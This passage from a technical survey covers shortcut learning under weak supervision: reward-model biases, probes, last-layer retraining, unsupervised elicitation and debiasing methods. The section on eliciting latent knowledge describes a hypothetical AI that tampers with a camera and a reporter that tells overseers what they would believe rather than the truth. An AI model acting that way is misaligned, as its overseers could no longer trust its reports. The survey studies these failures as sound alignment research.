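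### What if raters value the cue?

Some of these features may make a response better, since a longer answer may explain more and a list may be easier to follow. If raters value such features for good reasons, those features are part of the target concept, and a reward model that learns them is not taking a shortcut.

In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared responses that researchers had constructed to differ in quality. The better responses tended to be longer, and about 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance in choosing them was associated with length. The annotators could have been judging quality, length or both, and the paper warns against treating the whole 66% as length bias.

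Controlled pairs answer part of the objection. If raters prefer a list to the same content in a paragraph, they may well find the list easier to read, and the reward models' similar preference is then reasonable. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters usually rejected added length and jargon, so the reward models' stronger preference for those features is harder to defend as what people want. When the task is to find the right answer, a preference about style cannot justify ranking a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

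Raters' choices may also be a poor guide to what they value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form a preference on the spot from cues in the situation. When they excluded the annotators with the most inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that some labels depend heavily on unreliable raters, but it doesn't show that raters' preference for length or structure is unreliable.

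Treating a useful feature as pure bias can do harm. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Its responses became shorter but more confident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training with the same reward model but no length penalty left confidence and accuracy about the same as before, so penalizing length to remove one bias had created another.

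## Does the student still represent the target concept?

A student that sorts film reviews by the word "brilliant" may no longer represent whether a review is favorable, or it may still represent this but not use it to answer. Both students would give the same answers, but the second is much easier to repair, since a few clean labels could teach it to use the representation it already has.

In the linear theory, training can't destroy the concept. The fully trained two-feature student puts a weight of 0 on sentiment, but sentiment remains one of its features, and refitting the weights on clean labels would make the student use it again. Fine-tuning a language model changes the features as well as the weights on them, so only experiments can show whether the concept survives.

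### Probing after weak training

An experimenter can test whether the student still represents the target concept by using clean labels to train a linear probe on the student's activations. Burns and colleagues did this for a subset of their language tasks, using the strong model's final layer.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe with clean labels on the pretrained model | 72% |
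| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with clean labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on clean labels | 82% |

Training on a weak supervisor's labels made the correct answers easier for a probe to read from the student's final layer, closing 60% of the gap between 72% and 82% accuracy. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers, so the student's activations held information that was missing from its answers.

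These supervisors were small language models, so the result isn't evidence about a student that has learned a keyword rule. The probes also covered only the final layer, and the pretrained model may have represented the answers well in earlier layers. In that case, weak training partly moved information toward the output instead of creating it.

A probe also learns from its own clean labels, so its score can overstate how well the student represents the target concept. On film reviews, Lang and colleagues' word-based classifier reached 84.9% with clean labels and no pretrained representation. If a probe on a keyword-trained student scored 85%, that would be weak evidence that the student still represents sentiment.

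### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained image model on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They tested each model on ordinary images and on images with the background replaced by plain gray.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
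|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The model trained only on birds with matching backgrounds scored below chance on the worst group, yet it recognized the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. This shows that it still represented the target concept, even though its predictions followed the background when the two conflicted.

This model had already learned a good deal about birds from pretraining on ordinary photographs, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on two-part images. The top half showed the cue, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the concept, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the dataset. When the cue matched every training label, the network scored 0% on the worst group in all three datasets. But a linear classifier trained on its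 features with balanced data still distinguished 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy. It did poorly only on cars and trucks, which are much harder to distinguish than a 0 and a 1. When the cue did not match the label in 1% of the network's training images, the classifier succeeded on cars and trucks too.

This suggested a simple repair, *deep feature reweighting*. The developer trains a network as usual, discards its last layer, and trains a new one on a small set of correctly labeled examples in which every group is equally common. The rest of the network stays fixed. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on four standard datasets, with these results before and after retraining:

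| Dataset | Task | Cue | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

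Average accuracy fell because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the cue is useful. The worst-group results were close to those of Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data. The gains were smaller on the two language datasets, where the model was BERT.

Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that the network already has. When pictures had the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ordinary image classifier classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images stripped of their usual texture raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

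The new labels also have to break the correlation. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reported gains even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested several explanations and found that the gains came mainly from better group balance in the held-out data. When the balance was the same as in training, retraining gave no improvement. A developer who retrains the last layer on more labels from a keyword rule should therefore expect the model to keep relying on the keyword.

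All of these networks trained on correct labels, which never penalized them for using the concept. A heuristic labeler's labels do penalize the student for using it when the heuristic and the concept disagree, which might weaken the student's representation of the concept. Zhu and colleagues' experiments are somewhat reassuring, because a few clean examples corrected models that had trained on rule-based labels. But the experiments don't show whether those models had kept the concept or quickly relearned it.

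### Models trained to err when a name appears

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models on a heuristic labeler's mistakes. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. Every prompt contained a name. If the name was Alice, the training label was correct. If it was Bob, the label followed a rule that was sometimes wrong. Several of these rules were based on keywords.

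They then trained probes on the Alice prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are usually the same, so a probe might learn to detect either one. Testing it on the Bob prompts shows which it learned, because there the model answers by Bob's rule.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. Random guessing scores 0.5. As with PGR, they then measured the gap between a probe trained to predict Bob's labels and one trained to predict the correct labels on Alice's prompts, and calculated how much of it each probe closed. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When they trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest ones, it recovered 75%.

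| Task | Bob's rule | Gap recovered, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | Does the review contain any of 2,000 positive words? | 92% |
| Natural language inference | Does the second sentence contain a negation word? | 86% |
| Addition | Is the answer correct except for a first digit that is one too high? | 81% |
| Science questions | Does the proposed answer appear in the accompanying passage? | 40% |

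The sentiment result comes closest to testing the "brilliant" rule. The models labeled reviews by keyword when Bob's name appeared, but their activations still indicated the true sentiment.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. The final layer still contained the correct answer, but in a form that a probe trained only on Alice's prompts could miss. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 on that layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts.

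The main weakness of this evidence is that the models also trained on Alice's correct labels. They had to keep the concept to answer her questions, but training on the keyword rule's labels doesn't require a student to keep it. Another weakness is that the fine-tuning updated only small added components. Updating all the parameters lowered the best method's easy-to-hard recovery from 76% to 69% in a comparison that left out the largest model.

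### How long an unused concept lasts

Whether the student still represents the target concept may depend on how long training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar. Each symbol can expand into several interchangeable sequences, much as an idea can be worded in several ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only some of these expansions, for example three out of six.

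The models soon produced almost none of the deleted expansions. But when one appeared earlier in a sequence, they still treated it as equivalent to the ones they had kept and used it to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar delay.

Luo and colleagues attribute the later decline to noise in the training updates, which slowly shifts the parameters. The time to suppress a behavior is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to lose the representation is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Dividing the learning rate by ten therefore makes suppression take ten times as long and loss of the representation a hundred times as long. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters delayed or prevented this loss.

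Fine-tuning on weak labels is usually brief, so these results suggest that a student is more likely to ignore the concept than to lose it. The analogy is imperfect because the deleted expansions never appeared in the fine-tuning data, whereas reviews labeled by a keyword still express sentiment. Every conflict example trains the student not to use that sentiment, which could make the student lose the concept sooner.

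### Predicting what the labeler would say

A capable student might also keep the concept and learn to report what its labeler believes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this worry with an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe when it is gone. To predict that video, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

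The developers therefore train an extra component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on people's answers in situations that people can judge. At least two kinds of reporter would fit these answers. A *direct translator* converts the system's internal representation of the situation into an answer. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers unless the tampering is good enough to fool people.

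If the labels contain even one human mistake, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistake. This is the same problem as with the keyword rule, except that the student now predicts the labeler's whole judgment instead of checking for one word. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters fit equally well, so the outcome depends on which one training finds. Christiano and colleagues look for cases in which a training method could fail, so their argument doesn't establish how often real models become human simulators.

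By the same argument, a linear probe might fail to find a concept even when the information is present. The system might keep track of what is at every point in space without having any single feature for "the diamond is in the vault."

### Looking for the concept without labels

All the probes so far used clean labels, which developers may not have for the questions they care about most. *Unsupervised elicitation* tries to get correct answers from a model without any labels. One approach relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. *Contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, takes each review twice, once followed by "It is positive" and once by "It is negative", and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, the loss is

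(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The right term discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the input can bring this loss to zero. For example, p⁺ could be 1 and p⁻ 0 if a review contains "brilliant", and the reverse if it doesn't. The probabilities then add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero on every review, including those where the keyword predicts the wrong sentiment. This means consistency alone can't distinguish sentiment from the keyword.

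The proof doesn't establish which feature a probe will find in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two other unsupervised methods identified sentiment well. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the methods did no better than chance on sentiment and often sorted the reviews by the added word instead. Sentiment was still visible in the activations, but the added word was more prominent.

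Farquhar and colleagues got a similar result by adding a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with Alice's opinion chosen at random. The methods predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. This looks like a human simulator, but the researchers note that the probes might only be detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the proposed answer.

### When another feature is more salient than the truth

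In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data, using the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Besides CCS and similar probes, they tried a prompting method that repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples, and a probe trained with labels on an easier task.

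One dataset, LIAR, contains statements from a fact-checking website, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political stance. When the prompt asked for political stance, every method's answers matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels. When it asked for factual correctness, nearly every method's answers still matched the stance labels better, and the only exceptions combined many probes.

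The Civil Comments dataset contains comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except the repeated prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

They also applied the methods to pairs of solutions to GSM8K math problems, one correct and one incorrect, after adding a distracting feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair.

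| Feature added to a random solution | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with it | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Accuracy stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Accuracy stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods select whichever feature is most salient to the model. But they infer salience partly from what the methods select, so the explanation is somewhat circular without a separate measurement. On LIAR, a model of this size may also lack the information to tell whether many of the statements are true, which would make political stance easier to find than truth. Missing information is a less plausible explanation for the math problems, because the same methods did better on them before the researchers added a character's opinion.

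The experiments didn't include methods that fine-tune the model, such as weak-to-strong training. Combining several probes, or combining unsupervised training with labels from an easier task, sometimes helped but was not reliable.

### An arbitrary keyword that the search misses

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method that works with labels instead of activations. *Internal coherence maximization*, or ICM, searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a label set is

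score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same math problem that are both labeled correct.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor set of labels. The developer can then fine-tune the model on the result.

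With Llama 3 models, ICM matched training on clean labels for judging math solutions and recognizing common misconceptions. It also avoided some of the errors human labelers make. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it identified the man's post 80% of the time, the same as training on clean labels, while human annotators were right 60% of the time.

Wen and colleagues then designed a task on which ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem contained the word "sun", and defined that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance at picking the poem with "sun".

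Wen and colleagues treat this as a limitation because the keyword was the target. The same result would be desirable if the keyword were a supervisor's shortcut. Labels that follow "sun" could still get a high score if the model inferred the rule from the examples. If it predicted each of 1,000 labels with 95% probability, their log-probabilities would add up to about −51, compared with −693 for labels it could only guess with 50% probability. But the search starts from a few random labels, and nothing in the model's idea of a good poem would guide the search to labels that follow "sun".

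*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that coherence optimization methods succeed when the pretrained model's prior approximates the data well. These methods have no supervisor's labels to outweigh the prior, so the prior determines whether they succeed.

### Which shortcuts this avoids

Elicitation without labels can avoid a shortcut that comes only from the supervisor, such as an annotator's private rule about the word "sun" or a small model's idiosyncratic mistakes. A pretrained model elicited this way is never trained on the labels that would teach it the shortcut. The "brilliant" rule is probably another shortcut of this kind, since the unsupervised methods found sentiment in ordinary film reviews.

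An unsupervised method doesn't avoid shortcuts that are already salient in the inputs, such as a stated opinion, a political stance, or even a meaningless word in a prominent enough place. Some of the shortcuts human raters use are also salient in the inputs. If raters reward agreement with the user, discarding their labels may not help, because an unsupervised method can find agreement without them.

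Training on weak labels first could also make a cue more salient. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions, but 15% when trained on all the questions, including those on which the model followed Bob's rules. On review sentiment, recovery fell from 93% to 28%. The larger set also included harder questions, so Bob's rules may not explain the whole drop. Still, a developer who wants to avoid the supervisor's shortcut should probably try unsupervised elicitation on the pretrained model before training it on the supervisor's labels.

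## How can we find out which rule the student learned?

Probes of internal activations can show that a student still represents the target concept, but not that it uses the concept to answer. A developer has to test the student's behavior to find that out. Measuring agreement with the weak labels doesn't help, because agreement is highest for a student that has copied the shortcut. Measuring accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't help either, because students that follow different rules can score the same.

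In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments, and showed that test accuracy can fail to reveal them. They enlarged each training set by 20% with examples whose labels depended only on special tokens inserted into the text. On the original test data, classifiers trained on the enlarged sets were on average at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. On new examples labeled by the planted rule, they scored at least 99.7%, while ordinary classifiers scored 50%. The original test data didn't reveal the shortcuts because it never contained the tokens. A shortcut based on a word like "brilliant" can also go unnoticed, because the word appears mostly in test reviews where it gives the right answer.

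### Changing the cue and keeping the content

A developer who suspects that the student relies on a particular cue can change only that cue and check whether the student's answer changes. For the film reviews, this might mean replacing "brilliant" with "superb". A student that learned the keyword will switch from positive to negative every time, while one that learned sentiment should never switch. The mixed student will switch on some lukewarm reviews. This test doesn't need clean labels, because the edit preserves the review's sentiment, whatever it is.

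This test requires the developer to name the right cue. A student that responds to any word of high praise would pass the "superb" test but still mislabel "a brilliant cast with nothing to do".

The edit may also change more than the cue, especially if a language model does the rewriting and tidies up the text. *RATE* (2024) uses rewrites of rewrites so that both texts in a comparison carry the rewriter's side effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar comparison in their tests of reward models. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used rewriters from three companies, because an effect that appears with all three is less likely to be a side effect of one rewriter.

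Editing responses in both directions is a stricter test than editing in only one. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They then added the supposed cause to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For one reward model, 65% of the best explainer's proposals passed the first test, but only 48% passed both.

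*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combined edits with conflict examples. The researchers first checked whether a classifier predicted a cue's usual label unusually often on examples that contained the cue but had a different correct label. If it did, they removed the cue and measured how far the classifier's probability for that label fell. In MNLI, sentence pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had ten times the usual odds of being labeled a contradiction. Neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this cue, so a strong correlation in the training data doesn't establish that a model uses a cue.

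They also tested 13 sentiment-related cues in film reviews, using a BERT model trained on correct labels. Removing a cue while preserving the sentiment changed the model's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. A much larger change after replacing "brilliant" would therefore be good evidence that a student had learned the keyword rule.

### How many clean labels a conflict test needs

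Conflict examples test the student on natural text, but the developer needs clean labels to identify them. The developer may want to distinguish between two equally accurate students. The mixed student follows the keyword on half of the conflict examples, while the imprecise student agrees with the keyword on a tenth of them by accident.

Thirteen conflict examples are enough to tell a mixed student from an imprecise one. We call the student mixed if it gives the keyword's label on four or more of them, and imprecise otherwise. A mixed student has a 4.6% chance of being called imprecise, and an imprecise student has a 3.4% chance of being called mixed.

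The cost depends on how the developer finds those 13 examples.

| How the developer finds conflict examples | Clean labels needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Selects or writes them directly | 13 |
| Checks reviews on which a second model contradicts the keyword rule | 19 |
| Samples at random, when 20% are conflict examples | 65 |
| Samples at random, when 2% are conflict examples | 650 |
| Samples at random, when they are as rare as MNLI's exceptions to word overlap | About 19,600 |

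Searching for "brilliant" doesn't make conflict examples easier to find. Of the 500 reviews that contain it, 100 are unfavorable, the same 20% as in the whole collection. A second model that judges sentiment with 90% accuracy is more useful. It contradicts the keyword rule on 26% of reviews, and about 69% of those are real conflict examples. But this method misses the conflict examples that the second model gets wrong, which are probably the hardest ones. When conflict examples are very rare, it is easier to write them, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS.

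Conflict examples may also be unusually hard. For instance, the unfavorable reviews that contain "brilliant" may be sarcastic. A student trained on clean labels is therefore again the right comparison.

### Scoring reliance on known labeling rules

A developer who has the labeling rules can measure how much the student relies on all of them at once. März, Asgari and colleagues (2022) introduced a score for this in *XPASC*. It combines how much each word affects the student's predictions with whether the word is more closely tied to the class or to the rule that assigned the label.

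The first step is to delete a word and see how the prediction changes. If P(c) is the classifier's probability for class c with the word and Q(c) is the probability without it, the word's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

importance = sum over classes of P(c) × ln(P(c) / Q(c)).

The next step measures association. One version uses positive pointwise mutual information, or PPMI, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

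PPMI(word, class) = ln(P(word and class) / (P(word) × P(class))), or zero if this is negative.

The same formula gives the word's association with a labeling rule. The score uses the difference,

association = PPMI(word, class) − PPMI(word, rule),

added up over all the rules that matched the text. Finally, XPASC multiplies each word's importance by its association, averages the products over all texts and words, and adds 1. A lower score means heavier reliance on words tied to the rules.

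Suppose half of a set of reviews are labeled positive, and one of several rules assigns that label to the 5% of all reviews that contain "brilliant". The word's PPMI is ln 2 (0.69) with the positive class and ln 20 (3.00) with the rule, so its association is −2.30. If deleting "brilliant" lowers the probability of a positive label from 95% to 60%, the word's importance is 0.33 and it contributes −0.77 to the average. If the probability only drops to 93%, it contributes −0.008.

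The score is only useful when each class has several rules. März and colleagues calculate it from the weak labels, since clean ones may not exist. If a single keyword rule labels every review, the class and the rule always match, so every association is zero and the score is 1 whatever the student has learned. The score also works word by word, so it would not detect reliance on length or tone.

### Less reliance is not always better

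März and colleagues used XPASC to study KnowMAN, their earlier method for discouraging reliance on labeling rules. KnowMAN trains a classifier together with a second network, which predicts which rule labeled each example. Both use the same internal representation of the text, and training adjusts that representation to make the rule harder to predict. A setting called λ controls how strongly training does this, and a value of zero turns it off.

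They tested KnowMAN on spam comments, film reviews, questions sorted by type, and sentences that may say two people are married. XPASC generally rose with λ, as intended, though less clearly for the questions. But predictions were best at intermediate values of λ, which were 2 for spam, 0.5 for film reviews and marriages, and 0.001 for questions. For film reviews and marriages, performance fell once λ exceeded 1.

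One likely reason is that the rules carry information about the class. A rule that matches the word "wife" often identifies marriage correctly, so a representation that hides which rule matched also hides some of the evidence for the class.

A high XPASC score can also come from a classifier that has learned very little. If deleting a word never changes the prediction, every word's importance is zero and XPASC is exactly 1. On the film reviews and the questions, classifiers trained on labels from Snorkel, a label model, had the highest XPASC and the lowest accuracy. In the earlier KnowMAN experiments, a Snorkel-based classifier labeled only 49% of film reviews correctly.

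Individual predictions give more direct evidence that KnowMAN can change which words a classifier relies on. März and colleagues looked for examples in which setting λ to 4 changed the most important word from one tied to a misleading rule to one tied to the correct class. In one favorable review, the most important word changed from "I" to "GREAT". They found 267 such cases among 5,734 marriage examples, but only 12 among 1,382 spam comments and 7 among 39,998 film reviews.

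### Why unlabeled data cannot settle the matter

A developer with no suspected cue might hope to find the problem by collecting more unlabeled data and comparing the student with its supervisors. As Li and Cai proved with their two worlds that differ only in the correct labels, this can fail even with unlimited data. The example uses three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. There are two supervisors:

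supervisor 1 = 2u + z + v

supervisor 2 = −2u + z − v.

A student trained on supervisor 1's labels learns 2u + z. The correct label is ½u + v in world A and its negative, −½u − v, in world B.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Average squared error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Better choice | Use the supervisor directly | Train the student |
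| Best weight on supervisor 1 when mixing both supervisors' labels | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The developer sees the same data in both worlds, so any method of deciding whether to train the student will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

The theorem is about whether the student improves on its supervisor, not which rule it follows. We don't need clean labels to find out that a student responds to "brilliant." But whether the word is a shortcut or part of the target depends on what the labels are meant to record, and we can't learn that from the reviews alone. In an edit test, the developer supplies this information by deciding which changes should not affect the answer.

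Clean labels also provide this information, and sometimes very few are enough. In Li and Cai's example, multiplying the correct label by v gives 0.5 or 1.5 in world A and −0.5 or −1.5 in world B. If the developer knows that these are the only two possible worlds, one exact clean label is enough to tell them apart.

Real problems need more labels because the labels are noisy and there are more possibilities. But to choose how to weight m supervisors, the developer has to estimate at most m − 1 unknowns, even if the student has thousands of features. The expected loss from choosing badly is proportional to the number of unknowns divided by the number of clean labels.

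Li and Cai also simulated deciding whether training would help for many supervisors at once. When all the decisions depended on the same unknown, about 100 to 110 labels kept the chance of any mistake at 10%, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When each decision depended on a different unknown, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

Labeling a random sample can still miss rare cases. If a type of review makes up a share p of the data, a random sample of n reviews misses it entirely with probability (1 − p)^n. For a type that makes up 1% of reviews, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none. Li and Cai's bounds contain the same term, and more unlabeled data doesn't reduce it.

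### Explanations rarely reveal an unsuspected cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether tools for explaining a model's predictions can reveal shortcuts nobody had thought of. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, then applied three kinds of tool. The first highlights the important parts of an image, the second measures the model's reliance on concepts the user specifies, and the third ranks training examples by their influence on the model.

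In a study with 200 participants, only the concept-based tool helped people detect the problem, and only when the cue was visible and the researchers had told them what to look for. Highlighting also produced false alarms, suggesting that the model relied on a cue it did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanation tools may be effective for unknown cues.

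Tools for text have similar problems. Bastings and colleagues applied four common highlighting methods to one sentence about a film. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest importance, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer would have learned little from these results about whether the classifier relied on actors' names.

### Searching for cues with language models

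Newer methods use a language model to propose cues, then test them by editing texts. Ravuru and Srivastava have the language model write each proposal as a small program that checks whether a text contains the cue. Wang and colleagues start from responses that a reward model scored, keep the most promising proposals, and generate variations on them. They count a cue as a bias if the reward model prefers it but a strong language model acting as judge does not.

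In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) look for cues that affect a language model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasons. To measure how many such cues their method misses, they instructed a model to favor or disfavor particular features of loan applicants and other candidates without mentioning those features in its reasoning.

| Search | What it found | What it missed or rejected |
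|---|---|---|
| Ravuru and Srivastava, classifiers trained on MNLI | 9 of 10 proposed cues affected BERT, and 6 affected RoBERTa | The other proposals failed the edit tests |
| Ravuru and Srivastava, toxic comments | Cues covering 6 of 8 demographic groups | "Male" and "female" |
| Wang and colleagues, a leading reward model | 10 of 17 final candidates held up on new data | No final candidates in 13 of 20 topics |
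| Arcuschin and colleagues, 40 hidden biases | 34 | 6 |
| He and colleagues, three reward models | 38% to 48% of proposed explanations passed both edit tests | The rest failed at least one |

Some of the discoveries would have been hard to guess. Wang and colleagues found that, for political questions, the reward model often preferred answers with three spaces between words. The search found this cue by luck. One sampled response contained a typo, which led to a proposal about typos, then one about repeated words, and then one about extra spaces.

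Most of these figures measure the share of proposals that held up, not the number of cues the search missed. The hidden biases are more informative because Arcuschin and colleagues knew how many there were. All six misses occurred because the method's check of the model's stated reasons wrongly counted ordinary financial language as a mention of the bias. But the 85% success rate may not apply to cues that no language model would propose. The method also discarded 42% of proposed cues in its main experiments because the edits changed too much else, and some of those cues may have been real.

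Wang and colleagues added artificial biases to a reward model's scores to measure how often the language model failed to propose the right cue. It was most likely to propose the cue when some of the sampled responses contained it and others didn't, and less likely when the cue was very rare or nearly universal. Their method also relies on a judge, so it can't detect a bias that the judge shares. Agreement with the user could be one such bias, because AI judges strongly favored it in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment.

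Simple word statistics miss more. On the toxic comments, the ten words most strongly associated with the labels were all insults, and none referred to any of the eight demographic groups. Ravuru and Srivastava's programs can also express cues such as length or the number of items in a list, but not a topic or a writing style.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tests candidate criteria for predicting preferences by comparing only examples that have the same value of a suspected cue. A criterion that actually tracked a planted token ranked preferred examples above others 70% of the time overall, but only 50%, no better than chance, when the token was held fixed. Two genuine criteria did about as well with the token fixed as they did overall. The full audit caught both planted cases and wrongly flagged none of 112 genuine quality criteria. However, its statistical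 tests flagged only 6 of 68 criteria known to be irrelevant to quality, and the audit relied on a separate judgment of what each criterion measures to catch the rest.

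## What changes to training make the shortcut less likely?

A developer with some clean labels for conflict examples can often correct a student by retraining its last layer. Without such labels, the developer needs another source of information about the concept or the cue, such as the student's own predictions, a second supervisor, or a description of the shortcut. The best-known debiasing methods get this information from exceptions to the shortcut in the training set, so they depend on those exceptions being labeled correctly.

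### Giving more weight to the exceptions

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first model only long enough to learn the shortcut. It then collects the training examples that model gets wrong, counts each several times, and trains a second model on the reweighted data. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the first model's errors. The second model reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. Averaged over four datasets, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and the method of Sagawa and colleagues, without needing group labels for the training data.

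The method still needs a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training.

*Learning from Failure* trains two networks at once. A special loss pushes one of them toward easy patterns, and the other learns from examples weighted by

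weight = biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + other network's loss).

An example gets a weight near 1 when only the biased network does poorly on it. In one test, the networks were trained to recognize handwritten digits whose color matched the label in 99.5% of training images. On test images where color was uninformative, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 63.4%.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, use a small model to capture the shortcut. They fine-tune a 4-million-parameter BERT on MNLI, freeze it, and add its scores to those of a larger BERT while the larger one trains. Learning what the small model already predicts does little to reduce the training loss, so the larger model learns mostly from the small one's mistakes. After training, they keep only the larger model. Its accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the HANS pairs where word overlap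 gives the wrong answer, but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on pairs where overlap gives the right answer.

None of these methods finds anything useful in the 1,000 film reviews labeled by the word "brilliant".

| What the first model learns | Reviews on which it contradicts the label | Effect of giving them more weight |
|---|---|---|
| The keyword | None | None |
| Sentiment | The 200 conflict examples, all mislabeled | Stronger pressure to learn the keyword |

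Suppose the first model learns sentiment and each of the 200 conflict examples then counts five times. The wrong labels outweigh the correct ones by 1,000 to 800. In the linear theory, a student that could represent only sentiment was safe from the keyword rule. With these weights, its best fit to the labels is −0.11 × sentiment, so it gets every review wrong.

The other two methods fail in a similar way. If the biased network has learned the keyword and gives every label a probability of 99%, its loss is 0.01 on every review, so the loss doesn't single out the conflict examples. If a small frozen model supplies the keyword's answer with the same confidence, an undecided larger model gets only about 2% of the usual training signal. Sanh and colleagues tested something close to this case by adding a marker to MNLI examples that indicated the correct label with a chosen probability. As that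 probability neared 1, their method's accuracy dropped too, because few exceptions were left to learn from.

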